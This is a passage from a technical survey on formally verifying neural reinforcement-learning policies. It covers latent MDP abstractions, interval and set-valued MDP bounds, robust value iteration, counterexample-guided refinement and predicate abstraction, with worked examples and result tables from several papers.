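This example also shows why the bound can be far too pessimistic. The latent robot crosses the warehouse at the right average speed, so the latent model may predict whole trips well even though its loss is high. The 2023 paper offers some evidence of this. From the starting state, the distilled policy's discounted return in the latent MDP differed from its measured return in the environment by between 0.04 and 4.3, on a scale that can run from −50 to 50. However, this result covers only average returns from one starting state and proves nothing about failures.

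The scores in the last column also need careful reading because they are discounted. For the pendulum, failure means ending an episode outside the safe region, so it always comes late. If every episode in the latent MDP ended at step 200, each failure would count for only $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. A score of 0.035 would then mean a failure probability of about 0.26.

The latent MDPs are also small compared with COOL-MC's chains of almost three million states. The 2023 lander experiments used 16,384 latent states instead of the earlier 65,536 to make verification easier. One likely reason is that a learned network can give every latent state some probability of coming next. The number of transitions then grows with the square of the number of states, to 268 million for 16,384 states and 4.3 billion for 65,536.

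### Rare states and the starting state

Even a much smaller loss would not rule out large errors in rarely visited states, where failures are most likely to go unnoticed. Suppose the robot spends one step in 1,000 in the loading bay, where it crashes with probability 0.10, but the latent MDP gives crashes there probability 0. This mistake adds only $0.001 \times 0.10 = 0.0001$ to the transition loss. If the rest of the model is perfect, the average bound correctly guarantees an error of at most 0.01. Yet for a robot that is already in the bay, the error is about 0.10. The bound for individual states is too loose to help, since it is $0.01 / 0.001 = 10$.

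With continuous states, the bound for individual states is usually infinite because a run almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so $\xi(s)$ is normally zero. For the continuous tasks in Delgrange and colleagues' experiments, the bound therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that all states with the same latent state behave similarly when the losses are small.

The long-run distribution depends on ergodicity, the assumption that under any policy the system settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. A robot that stays wrecked after a crash violates this assumption, but a simulator that restarts after every episode satisfies it. The averages then cover many episodes, and a crash is a brief event before the next restart.

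Most safety requirements concern runs from a given start, and for these the coupling argument from the previous section gives a better bound. Suppose every episode lasts $k$ steps, and let $L_P$ be the average loss per step over such episodes. The real and latent runs then separate within an episode with probability at most $kL_P$, so their failure probabilities differ by at most $kL_P$, with no discounting. For episodes of 200 steps, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 with this bound requires a loss of at most 0.00005. With the lander's loss of 0.13, the bound exceeds 1 once episodes reach eight steps.

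### Which policy did the verifier check?

Both papers state that the guarantees apply only to the distilled policy, not the original network. Delgrange and colleagues treat the distilled policy as the one to deploy, so they need it to perform as well as the original. It matched the original's performance on all five tasks and sometimes exceeded it. They suggest that distillation can remove some fragility, since the distilled policy must act the same way throughout each latent state, while the original may react to tiny differences.

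This is a reasonable answer if the user is willing to replace the network. But the comparison used average returns over 30 episodes, which can't detect rare failures. A policy that never fails in 30 episodes could still have a failure probability of almost 0.1, at 95 per cent confidence. Distillation also took a lot of work for policies very sensitive to noise, such as those for some robotics simulations.

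A distilled policy can also reach states that the original policy never visited, for which the encoder had no training data. The 2021 paper proposes either training the original policy from random starting states or letting the distilled policy choose some of the actions during data collection.

Anyone who keeps the original network needs a further argument. If the two policies choose different actions with probability up to 0.01 in each state, the bound from the previous section allows their failure probabilities to differ by as much as 0.63 over 100 steps.

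The same question arises when the simpler policy is a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of tests such as "is the speed above 0.3?". Each leaf of the tree covers a region in which the action is constant, so a verifier doesn't have to bound a network's output there. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, builds such trees by imitation. It runs the current tree, records the action the network would choose in each state the tree reached, and fits a new tree, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. A proof about the tree doesn't carry over to the network, even if the two almost always agree. The edited taxi network described earlier failed its requirement despite choosing an optimal action in almost every state.

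A tree simplifies the policy but leaves the environment as large as before. The verifier still needs a way to handle the environment's states and a model of the environment, which the latent methods learn. Delgrange and colleagues mention 2020 work by Alamdari and colleagues that distils neural policies into trees but gives no guarantee on the quality of the abstraction.

*1-2-3-Go!* (2024) handles large environments by computing optimal policies for small versions of an MDP, fitting a decision tree to them, and applying the tree to much larger versions. A tree learned from warehouses with two and three robots might work well in one with 20. But the exact results cover only the small warehouses, so the tree's failure probability in the large one must be verified separately or estimated statistically from simulation.

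### Keeping the model up to date

Later work tries to make latent models part of a larger system. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains policies directly on the latent states, which removes the distillation step, and uses these policies as building blocks for a high-level planner. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), Delgrange argues against training a policy first and verifying it afterwards, because the environment and the goals may change. The paper proposes a research agenda for agents that keep a model of their world and verify it continuously as they learn.

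Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. For example, a delivery robot that trained mainly in a central corridor might find a shortcut that its model predicts is safe only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. An error estimate averaged over past visits would barely reflect this problem. The proposed remedy is to estimate the error separately for different parts of the environment, update the estimates with new data, and have the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence.

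Another part of the agenda has a language model write the world model. When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, the language model would write a small PRISM program to describe it. A model checker like Storm would test the program against the requirements and return any counterexamples for the next revision. Storm can prove that a policy is safe in such a program, but confirming that the program describes the warehouse correctly requires data from the warehouse.

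## Can interval abstractions bound the failure probability of a neural policy?

The latent models in the previous section came from recorded runs, and their guarantees held only on average. If we have the network's weights and the environment's equations of motion, we can instead divide the continuous state space into regions and compute bounds that hold for every state in a region. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) did this for deterministic policies, and their 2022 paper extended the method to stochastic ones.

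### Regions where the policy does one thing

In the experiments of the 2020 paper, the only randomness comes from faults, which make each action run twice instead of once with probability 0.2. The failure probability from a single starting state would be easy to compute, because each step has two possible outcomes and seven steps lead to at most $2^7 = 128$ final states. But a pendulum can start at any angle and speed within a range, so computing the probability separately for each starting state would take infinitely many calculations.

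The method therefore works with boxes, which give each state variable a range:

1. Take a box of starting states and find the parts of it where the network always chooses the same action. To test for action $a$, the method adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses $a$ and positive elsewhere. If the upper bound on this output over a box is below 0, the network chooses $a$ everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is above 0, it never does. Otherwise, cut the box in half and test each half.
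2. For each part and each outcome of the fault, compute a new box that contains every possible next state.
3. Repeat from the new boxes until they reach the horizon or touch the unsafe region.

A box that straddles the boundary where the policy switches actions never passes either test, so the splitting stops at a chosen precision. The abstraction must allow both actions in any undecided box for the result to be sound.

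The result is an MDP, even though the policy is fixed, because the abstraction doesn't record which part of the box the real state lies in. Each abstract state therefore has a choice over that part, and taking the worst choice every time gives an upper bound on the failure probability.

Bacci and Parker tested networks with three layers of 64 units over seven steps. The pendulum, with two state variables, needed about 160,000 abstract states. This rose to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting the starting boxes that had high bounds on failure probability. The splitting revealed new starting regions where failure within seven steps is impossible. A pole balanced on a cart, with four variables, needed up to 75,000 abstract states. The pendulum and cart runs took about 50 and 30 minutes, respectively.

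### When the probabilities vary within a region

A stochastic policy is harder to abstract than a deterministic one. The softmax function turns the network's scores into action probabilities that usually change slightly from one state to the next, so we can't divide the state space into finitely many regions where they are constant. In 2022, Bacci and Parker instead gave each action in a region an interval that contains its probability in every state of that region, which makes the abstraction an interval MDP.

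To find the intervals, they first bound the network's scores with mixed-integer linear programming. A solver maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A ReLU unit with input $y$ and output $z$ fits this format if we add a switch $d$ that must be 0 or 1 and a constant $M$ larger than any value in the network:

$$0 \le z - y \le M d, \qquad 0 \le z \le M(1-d).$$

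Setting $d = 0$ forces $z = y$ and $y \ge 0$, while setting $d = 1$ forces $z = 0$ and $y \le 0$. Because the solver treats all the units together, its bounds on each score are exact apart from rounding. For the two-unit network in the first section, whose output is the absolute value of $x$, it would return the true range of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2. But the solver may have to search a huge number of on-off patterns.

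The softmax function itself isn't linear, so the method applies it afterwards. Suppose the score for action $a$ lies between $l_a$ and $u_a$. An action's probability rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. The highest possible value therefore combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of the others:

$$U_a = \frac{e^{u_a}}{e^{u_a} + \sum_{b \ne a} e^{l_b}}, \qquad L_a = \frac{e^{l_a}}{e^{l_a} + \sum_{b \ne a} e^{u_b}}.$$

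(The formula printed in the 2022 paper has $1 - l_b$ in place of $l_b$. This is presumably a misprint, since the result would not always be an upper bound.)

For example, if the first of two actions has a score in $[1, 2]$ and the second has a score in $[0, 1]$, the first action's probability is between $e^1/(e^1 + e^1) = 0.50$ and $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) \approx 0.88$. The second's is then between 0.12 and 0.50.

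These intervals can be much wider than necessary because the scores may rise and fall together. If the first score is always 1 higher than the second, the first action's probability is 0.73 throughout the region. With two actions, we could avoid this by bounding the difference between the scores, which is also linear and determines the probability.

### Robust value iteration

Once the intervals are in place, robust value iteration computes the failure bound. It is the step-by-step calculation from the first section, except that at every step it also picks the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Let $j$ range over the parts of region $\hat s$, and let $\hat s_{j,a}$ be a region that contains every state to which action $a$ can lead from part $j$. If $\hat s$ is not unsafe and $k > 0$, then

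$$\hat p_k(\hat s) = \max_j\, \max_{q}\, \sum_a q(a)\,\hat p_{k-1}(\hat s_{j,a}),$$

where $q$ ranges over all ways to assign probabilities to the actions that respect the intervals for part $j$ and sum to 1.

We can find the worst $q$ without a general-purpose solver by giving every action its lowest allowed probability, then distributing the rest, starting with the action that leads to the region with the highest failure bound. Suppose the first action in our example leads to a region with a failure bound of 0.02 and the second to one with a bound of 0.30. The worst assignment gives each action 0.50, so the new bound is $0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.16$. If the true probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 throughout, the same calculation gives about 0.096, so wide intervals account for about 0.064 of the bound.

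The soundness theorem from the first section, $p_k(s) \le \hat p_k(\hat s)$, still holds, and its proof by induction needs only a small addition for the intervals. Let $s$ lie in part $j$, and let $E(s,a)$ be the state that follows $s$ under action $a$. Then

$$p_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,p_{k-1}(E(s,a)) \le \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\hat p_{k-1}(\hat s_{j,a}) \le \hat p_k(\hat s).$$

The first inequality holds because $E(s,a)$ lies in $\hat s_{j,a}$, where the bound for $k-1$ steps is already proven. The second holds because the policy's true probabilities lie within the intervals and sum to 1, so they are among the assignments the method maximizes over. The published proof instead uses the upper end of every interval at once. In our example, these are 0.88 and 0.50, which sum to more than 1. The theorem is still correct, because the argument above doesn't use that step.

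The guarantee is only an upper bound on the failure probability. Choosing the lowest probabilities in the intervals wouldn't give a lower bound, because a region counts as unsafe if any of its states is unsafe.

### Choosing where to split

Narrower intervals need smaller regions, so the method splits each region until no action's interval is wider than a threshold $\varphi$. Because solving a mixed-integer program for every candidate region would be slow, the method first runs the network on 1,000 random states in the region. If the sampled probabilities differ by more than $\varphi$, it splits the region without calling the solver. Otherwise, it calls the solver. The samples affect where the method splits but not the final bounds, so they don't weaken the proof.

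To choose a cut, the method takes the action whose probability varies most and looks for a boundary between states where the action is likely and states where it is unlikely. For each allowed direction, it sorts the $m$ sampled states along that direction and tries every cutting point. It labels the states before the cut $Y_i = 1$ and those after it $Y_i = 0$, and computes the cross-entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(Y_i \log \pi_i + (1-Y_i)\log(1-\pi_i)\big),$$

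where $\pi_i$ is the action's probability in the $i$-th state. The cut with the lowest $H$ wins. Suppose four states in a row have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Cutting in the middle gives $H \approx 0.11$, while cutting after the first state gives 0.65. Two adjustments prevent bad cuts: the method gives more weight to rare probability values, and it sets a minimum thickness for the slices.

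This rule depends only on how much the policy varies, so it keeps splitting a region where the policy is erratic even if no action there is dangerous. Counterexample-guided methods are designed to avoid this unnecessary splitting.

### How much of a bound comes from the abstraction?

The 2022 experiments covered three control tasks with two or three actions. In the first, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. In the second, a car has to avoid hitting the car ahead, and in the third, the policy balances a pendulum. The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 units for the ball and 64 for the other tasks. These are some of the results:

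| Task | Steps | Threshold $\varphi$ | Shape of regions | Reuses regions? | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | 0.1 | rectangles | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | 0.1 | octagons | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Ball | 20 | 0.1 | rectangles | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | 0.1 | octagons | no | 16,837 | 0 | 111 |
| Car | 7 | 0.5 | octagons | no | 5,895 | 0.12 | 52 |
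| Car | 7 | 0.33 | octagons | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Car | 7 | 0.33 | rectangles | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Pendulum | 6 | 0.5 | rectangles | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

When a new region lies entirely inside an earlier one, the method reuses the earlier one and continues from there. This reduces the number of states but adds behaviour that the real system may not have.

All four rows for the ball describe the same network. With octagons, the method proved that the ball does not stop bouncing within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 came entirely from the abstraction.

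Rectangles do badly because they can't fit a slanted shape closely. If each step turned a square region by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around the result would have twice the area. After seven steps, the abstraction would cover 128 times the area that the system can reach, and a region that large is likely to overlap the unsafe states. An octagon can have sides at 45 degrees, so it would fit the turned square exactly. More flexible shapes don't always give tighter bounds, though. On the car task, regions with directions chosen to match the policy's decision boundaries gave a bound of 0.47 with reuse, while octagons with the same settings gave 0.078. Bacci and Parker suspect that the custom shapes grouped large areas together, which overlapped the unsafe region.

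The horizons in the table are typically the longest that the method could check in three hours. If each region splits in two and each half has two possible actions, each step multiplies the number of regions by four, which gives $4^7 = 16{,}384$ regions after seven steps and about a trillion after 20. The ball task reached 20 steps because its policy and motion are simpler.

Short horizons can also hide failures. In the car task, the car ahead drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The policy's car may start 3 metres behind at 32 metres per second, and it can brake at only 1 m/s². Even under full braking, the gap after $t$ seconds is $3 - 4t + t^2/2$ metres, which reaches zero after 0.84 seconds, so the car crashes from that start whatever the network does. Any correct bound over a horizon of at least 0.84 seconds must therefore be 1. The bound of 0.031 is valid for its seven steps, so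 they must cover less time than that, but checking a few more steps would raise the bound to 1.

### Noise in the environment

So far, each state has had only a few possible successors, one for each action or fault. But a gust of wind can push a drone by any amount within a range, so a state can have infinitely many successors. The usual approach is to divide the state space into a fixed grid and find an interval that contains the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell.

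Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, show how such intervals can lose information. They divide the noise into pieces $c$ with known probabilities $P(c)$. For a cell $s$, let $R(s,c)$ be the set of all states that the system can reach from $s$ when the noise falls in piece $c$. The probability of moving to cell $s'$ then lies between

$$\sum_{c\,:\,R(s,c) \subseteq s'} P(c) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{c\,:\,R(s,c) \cap s' \neq \emptyset} P(c).$$

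The lower bound counts the pieces that always lead into $s'$, and the upper bound counts those that may.

Their example has six cells and five equally likely pieces of noise. The first piece leads somewhere in cells 1 and 2, the second somewhere in cells 2 and 3, and so on. No piece is certain to lead to a particular cell, so every lower bound is 0. The upper bounds are 0.2 for cells 1 and 6 and 0.4 for the others. These intervals allow a system that moves to cell 1 with probability 0.2 and to cells 2 and 3 with probability 0.4 each, and so never reaches cell 5 or 6. The real system can't do this, because the fifth piece always leads to cell 5 or 6, which gives them a combined probability of at least 0.2.

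The same problem can inflate a failure bound. If cells 4, 5 and 6 are unsafe, the intervals allow a failure probability of $0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1$. The true probability is at most 0.6, because the first two pieces of noise never lead to those cells.

Set-valued MDPs fix this by keeping each piece of noise separate. With probability $P(c)$, the system moves to the set of cells that $R(s,c)$ touches, and the abstraction then assumes the worst cell in that set. For failure, the robust value iteration becomes

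$$\hat p_k(s) = \sum_c P(c) \max_{s'\,:\,R(s,c)\cap s' \neq \emptyset} \hat p_{k-1}(s').$$

In the example, this gives 0.6. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same grid and the same pieces of noise, a set-valued MDP never gives looser bounds than the interval MDP, even if we add intervals for groups of cells.

In one test, a fixed controller regulates the temperature of four rooms for 15 steps. Averaged over 100 random starting cells, the upper bound on the failure probability was 0.143 with intervals and 0.025 with sets, while practically every simulated run stayed safe. The set-valued calculation took 6.8 minutes, compared with 1.1 for intervals, and used almost three times as much memory.

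### Refinement may not help

*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) proves that a fine enough grid gives a tight bound for set-valued MDPs, under mild conditions on the noise and the dynamics, but not for interval MDPs built in the way just described.

We can see why by refining the six-cell example. Suppose there are 102 cells, the last 51 of them unsafe, and 101 equally likely pieces of noise, each of which still leads to two neighbouring cells. The intervals allow a probability of up to $1/101$ for the last cell and $2/101$ for each of the other 50 unsafe cells. These add up to 1, so the interval MDP's upper bound on the failure probability is still 1. In the set-valued MDP, only 51 of the 101 pieces can lead to an unsafe cell, which gives a bound of about 0.505. This is nearly exact, since the true value is at least $50/101$, or about 0.495. Making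 the cells smaller doesn't tighten the interval bound, because the reachable sets shrink at the same rate and still straddle two cells.

In a test with a single temperature variable, eight rounds of refinement brought the upper and lower set-valued bounds to within 2 percentage points of each other, but the interval bounds didn't improve.

Bacci and Parker's interval MDPs avoid this problem. They have no fixed grid, and each action leads to one newly computed region, so no reachable set has to fit into existing cells. Their intervals cover only the policy's probabilities, which vary less as regions shrink. However, creating new regions at every step also makes the abstraction grow quickly with the horizon.

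### The cost of a grid

A fixed grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but it doesn't grow with the horizon. With $\kappa$ cells along each of $n$ axes, the grid has $\kappa^n$ cells. Halving the cell width along each axis multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$, which is 16 for four variables and 256 for eight.

The temperature benchmark divides each room's safe range into 12 intervals. Each cell combines one interval from every room, and one extra cell covers everything outside the safe range. This gives 145 cells for two rooms, 1,729 for three and 20,737 for four. The number of noise pieces also grows, from 17 to 65 to 257. At the same resolution, eight rooms would need about 430 million cells and 65,500 noise pieces, or 28 trillion pairs of cell and noise piece.

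Storing the transitions can be worse still. An interval MDP may need two numbers for every pair of cells and every action, or $2\kappa^{2n}$ numbers per action. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce this by storing a separate set of intervals for each state variable. For each starting cell, the abstraction then has $n$ short lists of $\kappa$ intervals instead of one list of $\kappa^n$, which requires $2n\kappa^{n+1}$ numbers per action. With 30 cells per axis, one action and eight bytes per number, the two formulas give:

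| State variables | Cells | Intervals for every pair of cells | Separate intervals for each variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 13 MB | 0.9 MB |
| 4 | 810,000 | 10.5 TB | 1.6 GB |
| 6 | 729 million | 8.5 million TB | 2.1 TB |
| 8 | 656 billion | 6.9 trillion TB | 2,500 TB |

In practice, most pairs of cells have no transition worth storing, so the measured savings are smaller. For a robot moving in a plane, with two position and two speed variables, the full model would take 80 GB and the factored one took 3.4 GB, 23.6 times less. The factored version ran on a laptop with 18 GB of memory, while the older method ran out of memory. But both versions have the same number of cells, so factoring allows only a few more variables, whereas certificates don't need a grid.

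Factoring is valid only if the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in the others. A gust of wind that pushes a drone sideways and tilts it would violate this assumption unless a change of coordinates separates the two effects.

### Intervals from data

Nazeri and colleagues don't need the equations of motion. They sample transitions from each cell and use a known limit on how fast the dynamics can change to widen each observed next state into a box that contains the successor of every state in the cell under the same noise. They then count how many boxes lie inside or touch each interval along an axis to get probability bounds, which all hold at once with 95 per cent confidence.

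This takes a lot of data. The planar robot's guaranteed probability of reaching its goal was 50 per cent with 1,000 samples per cell and action, and 87 per cent with 25,000. There are 810,000 cells and nine actions, so the better result used about 180 billion samples, which a simulator can supply but a physical robot can't.

Intervals estimated from data also can't show that an event is impossible. If an event never occurs in $N$ samples, the upper bound on its probability is $1 - \beta^{1/N}$, where $\beta$ is the allowed chance of error for that one bound. The robot's abstraction has about 1.7 billion bounds, so $\beta$ is roughly $3 \times 10^{-11}$. With 25,000 samples, the upper bound for such an event is still about 0.001. If the event is leaving the safe area, the abstraction allows an almost certain crash in a long enough run even for a robot that never leaves, as it does for the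 patrolling robot described earlier.

Without a horizon, the lower ends of the intervals matter too. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) distinguishes models in which every possible transition has a lower bound above 0 from those in which some have a lower bound of 0. The worst case can remove a transition completely if its lower bound is 0. If a robot docks safely with a probability between 0 and 0.1 at each step, the worst case is that it never docks and remains exposed to danger forever. With a lower bound of 0.01, it is certain to dock eventually unless it crashes first.

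### Checking a given network

Most of these newer methods design a controller instead of checking an existing one. They choose the action with the best guaranteed result in each cell, so the controller takes the same action throughout the cell and the abstraction never has to handle a neural network. The temperature test did use a fixed controller, but it was a look-up table.

A neural policy may choose several different actions within one cell. To check it on a grid, a verifier could use the methods from the start of this section to find which actions the network can choose in each cell, then take the worst of them at every step. This would be sound and would combine the tighter set-valued bounds with a real network, but it would add a lot of computation to an already slow calculation. For the planar robot, bounding the network once in each of the 810,000 cells at a tenth of a second per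 cell would take about 22 hours on one processor. With six variables at the same resolution, it would take more than two years. The cells are independent, so the network could be bounded in many of them in parallel.

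## Can counterexamples steer an abstraction to the right level of detail?

A fixed grid and Bacci and Parker's splitting rule can both add detail where the policy is in no danger. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) adds detail only where a proof attempt has failed without it. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced it in 2000 for systems without probabilities:

1. Build a coarse abstraction and check it. If no path leads to an unsafe state, the concrete system is safe too.
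2. Otherwise, take a path that does lead to one, called the counterexample, and test whether the concrete system can follow it.
3. If it can, the system is unsafe.
4. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious. Split abstract states to rule it out and return to step 1.

In the warehouse example from the first section, the abstraction contains a path to the stairwell that the robot can't follow, because the robot enters one tile near the left edge and only the right edge leads to the stairs. The loop cuts this tile in half and leaves the other tiles unchanged. If the robot never crosses from the left half to the right, the stairwell is now unreachable in the abstraction and the proof is complete.

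### Counterexamples made of many paths

A single path to a crash proves that a system can crash, but rarely that it crashes too often. For example, the patrolling robot crashes with probability 0.001 at each step, so each path to a crash has a probability of at most 0.001. If the requirement is a crash probability of at most 0.5, the 693 most likely paths are needed to exceed that limit.

Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang adapted the loop to such cases in *Probabilistic CEGAR* (2008). Their method collects abstract paths to failure, most likely first, until their combined probability exceeds the permitted limit. To find the most likely path, a tool can give each transition of probability $p$ the length $-\log p$. Adding lengths then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path is the shortest, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm will find it. Spieker and colleagues use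 this conversion to extract the most likely faulty output from their chains of tokens.

A counterexample may be spurious even if every collected path is real. Suppose the robot starts at door A or door B, which the abstraction groups together, and then turns left or right with probability 0.5 each. From door A, a left turn leads to a crash with probability 0.06 and a right turn is safe. From door B, the risks are reversed. The true failure probability is 0.03 from either door, but the abstraction can combine the dangerous left turn from A with the dangerous right turn from B, which gives 0.06. If the limit is 0.05, the abstraction fails the check although the robot meets the requirement.

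The method therefore also computes $P_{\text{real}}$, the largest total probability of collected paths that the system can follow from any one starting state. If $P_{\text{unused}}$ is the probability of the abstract failures it hasn't collected yet, the counterexample is spurious whenever

$$P_{\text{real}} + P_{\text{unused}} \le p_{\max},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the limit. Here $P_{\text{real}}$ is 0.03 and $P_{\text{unused}}$ is 0, so the loop splits the starting group by door.

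For a plain limit on the failure probability, a finite set of paths is always enough to show a violation. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, prove that violations of some other PCTL safety requirements have no counterexample in the form of a set of paths, a tree or even a Markov chain. Their counterexamples are instead small MDPs, which can contain loops. For the patrolling robot, one state with a loop and one crash state replace all 693 paths. Finding the smallest such MDP is NP-complete, but a polynomial-time algorithm finds one from which nothing can be removed without losing the violation.

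### Lower and upper bounds from a game

In 2006, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker proposed treating an abstraction as a two-player game, an approach that doesn't use a list of paths. One player chooses which concrete state within a group the system is in, and the other makes the choices the model leaves open. Kattenbelt and colleagues built a refinement loop around this game in *A Game-Based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2010).

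Suppose a forklift driver in the warehouse can either wait or pass the robot, and we don't know how often the driver does each. The robot's crash probabilities are:

| Place | Driver waits | Driver passes |
|---|---|---|
| Either aisle | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Loading bay | 0.04 | 0.10 |

We want the failure probability for the worst possible driver, which is 0.02 in the aisles and 0.10 in the bay. If the abstraction groups all three places, the driver always passes, and the bounds depend on the player who chooses the place. Choosing an aisle gives a lower bound of 0.02, and choosing the bay gives an upper bound of 0.10. In general, if $c$ ranges over the driver's choices, the bounds for a group $B$ that is not unsafe are the smallest solutions of

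$$\ell(B) = \min_{s \in B}\,\max_c \sum_{B'} P(s,c,B')\,\ell(B'), \qquad u(B) = \max_{s \in B}\,\max_c \sum_{B'} P(s,c,B')\,u(B'),$$

with both bounds equal to 1 for unsafe groups.

The two bounds already prove a limit of 0.15 and refute a limit of 0.01. To decide a limit of 0.05, the loop splits a group whose two bounds rely on different concrete states, which separates the bay from the aisles. Both bounds for the aisles are then 0.02, and the policy never enters the bay, so the limit of 0.05 is proven.

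If one player made both kinds of choice, the lower bound for the aisles would be 0.01 even after the split. Refinement could never close that gap, because it comes from the driver's choices and not from the grouping. Once the policy is fixed and the environment has no choices left, only the choice of concrete state remains, and the game reduces to an MDP with a minimum and a maximum.

### Abstract states made of conditions

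All of these methods require knowing which transitions the abstraction contains, and with a neural policy those transitions depend on the network. Researchers at Saarland University have worked on this problem since 2022 under the name policy predicate abstraction. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) define abstract states by a list of true-or-false conditions, or predicates, such as $x \ge y$. States that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state, so $m$ predicates define at most $2^m$ abstract states.

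Suppose $x$ and $y$ take whole-number values from 0 to 5, the abstraction tracks only whether $x \ge y$, and an action available when $x \ge y$ reduces $x$ by 1. This action can turn the condition from true to false only in the five states where $x = y$ and both are at least 1. Without a policy, the abstraction must contain this transition, but with a policy, it contains the transition only if the network selects the action in at least one of those five states. If the network never does, the transition disappears, along with everything reachable only through it.

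The method answers each such question with an SMT solver, using constraints that describe the starting group, the action, the target group and every unit of the network. General-purpose solvers are too slow for this, so the method uses Marabou, a solver specialised for neural networks, which treats the integer variables as real numbers. If Marabou finds no solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it finds one with a fractional value such as $x = 2.5$, the method searches again with $x \le 2$ and with $x \ge 3$, so the final answer is exact.

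Each question to the solver involves only one decision of the network. Bounded model checking, the main alternative, has the solver search for a run of $L$ steps that ends in failure, so its constraints include $L$ copies of the network. In the 2022 experiments, it covered only four to six steps in 12 hours for tasks with six or eight blocks. For a sliding-tile puzzle with the largest network, it didn't complete even one step. Bounded model checking is good at finding short failures, but it can't prove safety beyond the length it has covered.

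### When the network chooses another action

In 2022, the researchers chose the conditions by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this step with CEGAR, which required handling a new kind of spurious path. Such a path is physically possible, but the network would choose a different action somewhere along it.

Suppose an abstract state covers the spot beside the stairwell at every battery level from 0 to 10. The network drives forward from there, down the stairs, only at level 9 or above, but the robot always arrives with its battery at level 6. The abstraction still contains a transition to the stairwell because the solver found a witness state in the group, say at level 9, where the network drives forward. The standard test ignores the network, and driving forward is also possible at level 6, so the test doesn't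 detect that the path is spurious.

The remedy, witness splitting, compares the witness with the state the robot reaches and adds a condition for each variable that differs. Here the new condition is "battery below 9". The method also derives the corresponding condition for earlier steps. If each step uses one unit of charge, "below 9 now" becomes "below 10 one step ago", so the abstraction can track the battery on the way to the stairs.

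The new condition only approximates the network's decision boundary. If the solver had returned level 10 as its witness, the condition would be "battery below 10", which would leave levels 6 and 9 together, and the loop would need another round. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tried to place the conditions better by working out which variables influence the network's decision. This sometimes saved time, but no version was consistently best.

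The loop tests only one concrete run per round, so it may miss a real failure and refine anyway. It still reaches the right answer eventually if the system is finite, because each round separates at least two states that the abstraction had grouped together, and this can happen only finitely many times.

### What the method has verified

The 2023 benchmarks are planning tasks with uncertain outcomes. In Blocksworld, the policy restacks blocks and must not put too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides tiles and must avoid certain positions. In Transport, a truck must not carry too heavy a load across a bridge. The networks have two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. Some take the cost of each move into account, which adds variables to the state.

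The researchers compared their tool with several methods in nuXmv, a general model checker, after writing the networks into its input language. These are some of the results, with a limit of 12 hours:

| Task | Units per layer | Result | Policy predicate abstraction | Fastest nuXmv method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 64 | safe | 82 s | none finished |
| 4 blocks, with costs | 64 | safe | 25,081 s | none finished |
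| 6 blocks | 64 | safe | 5,934 s | none finished |
| 8 blocks | 16 | safe | 29,156 s | none finished |
| 8 blocks | 32 | undecided | over 12 hours | none finished |
| 8-puzzle | 64 | safe | 42,286 s | none finished |
| 8 blocks, with costs | 16 | unsafe | 169 s | 8 s |
| Transport | 32 | unsafe | 64 s | 1,500 s |

Of 27 policies, the tool proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and it left 7 undecided. No method in nuXmv proved any policy safe, but for three of the unsafe policies, at least one was faster than the tool. With a simple search heuristic that looked first at abstract states resembling the unsafe ones, the tool solved seven more instances.

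Some of the "safe" results are weaker than they look because these networks may choose an unavailable action, which ends the run before it can fail. Deployed systems usually restrict the network to available actions. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added this restriction to the method and checked the same networks again. The results changed for two 8-puzzle policies. The one with 32 units per layer went from safe to unsafe, and the one with 64, which was undecided in their comparison run without the restriction, was also found to be unsafe. The restriction also makes the solver's queries harder. For six blocks and 16 units per layer, the time rose from 98 seconds to more than six hours.

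### Adding the probabilities back

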